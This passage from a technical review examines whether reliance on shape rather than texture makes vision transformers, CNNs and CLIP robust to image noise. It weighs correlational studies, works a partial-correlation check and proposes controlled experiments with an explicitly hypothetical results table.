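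Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias did not correlate significantly with the robustness score. Among the adversarially trained networks, robustness rose and then fell as shape bias increased. Greater shape bias was also associated with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Gavrikov and Keuper also tested the networks on filtered photographs. Networks that could classify some images from high frequencies alone tended to be more robust. If fine detail is mostly texture, this is the opposite of what you would expect from the hypothesis. But among the networks without adversarial training, those that did better with low frequencies alone were also moderately more robust. Perhaps it helps to be able to use more than one kind of information. The scores are also plain accuracies, so a network that is a better classifier overall will look more robust.

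These are correlations for CNNs, and the robustness score covers far more than noise. Gavrikov and Keuper plotted the same measures for ViT-B/16 models from five training methods and say these are in line with the ResNets, but don't analyse them in detail.

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, tested 43 models of many designs, including ViTs, and got a more favourable result than Gavrikov and Keuper. Shape bias on cue-conflict images had a rank correlation of 0.79 with average accuracy under noise, filtering and changes of contrast. The difference may well come from architecture, size and training data, which varied together across the 43 models. A large recent model can have a high shape bias and resist noise without one causing the other.

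Heinert and colleagues found a better predictor of robustness by testing each model on two altered versions of every photograph. One version smooths the texture and keeps strong edges. The other fills 32 irregular cells with random pieces of the photograph, which keeps texture but destroys the layout. They divided each model's average accuracy on the two versions by its accuracy on the originals, and this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.95 with robustness. This again suggests that models that can use either cue are more robust than models that prefer shape. However, both versions look odd, so the ratio may partly reflect how well a model tolerates unfamiliar images of any kind.

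### ViTs that favour shape or texture

Minoura, Hirakawa and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding of Feature Representation in Convolutional Neural Networks and Vision Transformer*, tested the hypothesis on ViTs more directly. They measured shape bias, accuracy on contour drawings of the ImageNet validation photographs, and error on ImageNet-C. Some of their results were:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on contour drawings | Error under Gaussian noise, relative to AlexNet |
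|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (CNN) | 82.3% | 7.1% | 50.8 |
| DeiT-B | 81.1% | 5.2% | 47.0 |
| Swin-B | 83.2% | 5.0% | 47.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | 84.2% | 12.6% | 37.1 |
| MAE-L (a ViT first trained to fill in missing patches) | 85.9% | 16.5% | 36.1 |
| DeiT III-L | 84.6% | 17.2% | 32.0 |
| DeiT III-L, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.8% | 23.9% | 42.5 |

Minoura and colleagues conclude that ViTs that rely on shape are robust to noise. The results are broadly consistent with this, since the models that recognized contour drawings well usually made fewer errors under noise than those that recognized them poorly.

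However, the exceptions are hard to reconcile with the claim that relying on shape protects against noise. Minoura and colleagues acknowledge that DeiT-B and Swin-B were less accurate on contours than the ResNet-152 but did better under noise. MAE-L was the only model without extra pre-training data that favoured shape over texture on cue-conflict images, yet DeiT III-L did better under noise. With extra pre-training on ImageNet-21k, DeiT III-L's accuracy on contour drawings rose by 7 points, but its error under noise also rose by a third.

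The models also differ in size, data and training recipe, so even a perfect correlation between reliance on shape and robustness to noise wouldn't show that one causes the other. DeiT III's training on blurred images, for instance, could improve how well it handles corrupted images without changing how much it relies on shape.

### CLIP during training

Following one model through its training removes the differences in architecture. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tested saved copies of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 from its random starting weights to epoch 65. They measured four things at each stage:

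- *Accuracy* on CIFAR-100, where the model chooses the class whose description best matches the image.
- *Agreement with human judgements of image quality*. If people think that a distortion badly damages a photograph, the model's vectors for the original and the distorted version should be far apart.
- *Texture bias*, the share of cue-conflict images that match a description of the texture better than a description of the shape.
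- *Noise sensitivity*, the share of accuracy lost when the images contain Gaussian noise.

If accuracy falls from 60% to 45% under noise, for example, noise sensitivity is 0.25.

Accuracy rose throughout training, while the other three measures peaked early and then declined together. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues propose that CLIP relies first on simple, texture-based features, which noise easily disturbs, and later on more abstract features based on shape. Agreement with people may have declined because judging the quality of a photograph involves noticing small distortions, which a model that recognises objects well may learn to ignore.

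The correlation between texture bias and noise sensitivity was 0.62, but almost any two quantities that decline over the same training run will correlate. The saved copies also aren't independent, since each one develops from the one before it.

The published correlations allow a rough check. Texture bias has a correlation of 0.85 with human agreement, and noise sensitivity has one of 0.84. A partial correlation removes the part of a relation that two measures share with another measure:

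$$\frac{0.618-0.852\times 0.836}{\sqrt{(1-0.852^2)(1-0.836^2)}}\approx -0.33$$

Once human agreement is held constant, texture bias and noise sensitivity are no longer positively correlated. If accuracy is held constant instead, the partial correlation is still about 0.48. Because the sign of the correlation depends on which variable is held constant, we can't tell from these curves what causes what, or conclude that texture bias protects CLIP from noise.

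The noise test also differs from the one in ImageNet-C. CIFAR-100 photographs are 32 pixels wide, so they must be enlarged about sevenfold for a ViT with 224-pixel inputs. Each noisy pixel becomes a blotch about 7 pixels wide, and a 16-pixel patch covers little more than 2 × 2 of the original pixels. The model can therefore average away much less of the noise within a patch.

An experimenter could test whether texture bias makes CLIP more vulnerable to noise by reducing that bias in an early checkpoint, without otherwise continuing its training, and then measuring its resistance to noise again.

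### An apparent conflict over CLIP

In Burgert and colleagues' suppression tests, a CLIP ViT came closest to people when shape or texture was weakened. Yet in Kim and colleagues' survey of 1,174 models, supervised ViTs ranked above CLIP ViTs under Gaussian noise. CLIP ViTs should have ranked higher if they can recognize images without texture and noise mainly hides texture.

Heinert and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same 16 categories, so their results are a useful check:

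| Model | Original photographs | Texture smoothed | Pieces rearranged | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 97.2% | 79.9% | 75.8% | 90.0% | 74.9% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 99.4% | 69.9% | 93.1% | 90.9% | 70.9% |

CLIP leads by 10 points when texture is removed and by 4 under blur, but it has no advantage under noise. The 0.9-point difference under noise is too small to rank the models, since there were only 1,200 photographs. Which model is ahead also depends on how one reads the noise figures. Heinert and colleagues call them relative, but also describe them as the accuracy that remains. If they are plain accuracies, dividing them by accuracy on the original photographs puts CLIP slightly ahead, at 92.6% against 91.4%.

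The models differ in more than their pre-training. This CLIP model uses larger patches and classified images by comparing them with short descriptions, while the supervised ViT used a classifier trained on ImageNet. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of ViT-B/16s, the CLIP models were fine-tuned on ImageNet, which removes the second difference but may also change which features the models use.

Preprocessing probably explains part of the conflict. In a fine-tuning experiment, Kim and colleagues linked CLIP's weakness under noise to the small constant by which it divides its inputs. A suppression test that smooths photographs could easily miss this weakness, because smoothing adds no random variation for the constant to magnify.

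The two studies also used different measures. Kim and colleagues measured changes in rank, and the CLIP models could drop further because they were highly accurate on clean images. Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy models retained in 16 broad categories.

The two results could both be true even if the models and measures were identical, because a ViT might recognise a tabby well without its fur texture and still mistake a noisy wall for fur. The CLIP result is therefore evidence that being able to recognise objects without texture isn't enough to resist noise, but not that this ability is useless, since a CLIP model that depended more on texture might do even worse.

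### Altering edges and textures in noise

No published experiment seems to vary edges and textures separately in a ViT's input while noise is present. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* replaces textures and keeps outlines, but it doesn't add noise, and it tests encoding instead of classification.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) also provides indirect evidence, from adversarial perturbations that destroy nearly all of an image's texture but leave part of its edges. If ViTs are better at using shape, a ViT should have recognised these images better than a CNN did. But when the perturbations were computed for another CNN, the ViT retained 8 to 11 points less of its accuracy at all but the weakest settings. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a perturbation computed for one CNN may preserve patterns that other CNNs also use, and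 because it isn't random noise.

A *factorial* experiment, which tests every combination of several changes, could test the chain directly. The experimenter would make four versions of each photograph: one unaltered, one with its texture replaced by a plain filling, one with its contours distorted but its texture intact, and one with both changes. They would then add the same random noise to all four, at several strengths. The alterations must come first, because replacing the texture of a noisy photograph would also remove some of the noise.

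With invented accuracies for one ViT, the result could look like this:

| Image | No noise | Moderate noise |
|---|---|---|
| Contours and texture intact | 90% | 75% |
| Only contours intact | 75% | 70% |
| Only texture intact | 60% | 25% |
| Neither intact | 10% | 8% |

Without noise, adding texture to contours raises accuracy by 15 points, from 75% to 90%. With noise, it adds only 5. Adding contours to texture raises accuracy by 30 points without noise and 50 with it. This ViT would fit the chain, because noise makes texture nearly useless to it and contours more valuable. If noise instead cut accuracy with only contours from 75% to 30%, the contours wouldn't have survived in a form the ViT could use. And if noise barely reduced accuracy with only texture, it wouldn't have hidden the texture.

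The altered images would be unfamiliar to the model, so the experimenter should use several fillings and distortion strengths. Very strong noise is also uninformative, because accuracy approaches chance in every condition and both cues seem useless.

This experiment would show which cue a particular ViT uses in noise, but not whether relying more on contours would make it more robust. Testing that requires training several copies of the same ViT on the same photographs, with the same preprocessing and number of training passes. Some copies would train on versions where objects have textures from other classes, such as a cat with elephant skin, so that texture no longer predicts the label. The others would train on versions where textures are swapped only within a class, such as a tabby with a Siamese cat's fur. Both groups would train on a similar variety of surfaces, but only the first would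 have to rely on shape.

None of the copies would train on noise. The experimenter would check that the groups differ in how much they rely on contours, then test them all on ordinary photographs with added noise. If the copies trained with swaps between classes did better than those trained with swaps within a class, the advantage would come from reliance on shape. If both did equally well and beat copies trained without swaps, the benefit would come from the variety of surfaces, as Mummadi and colleagues found for CNNs.
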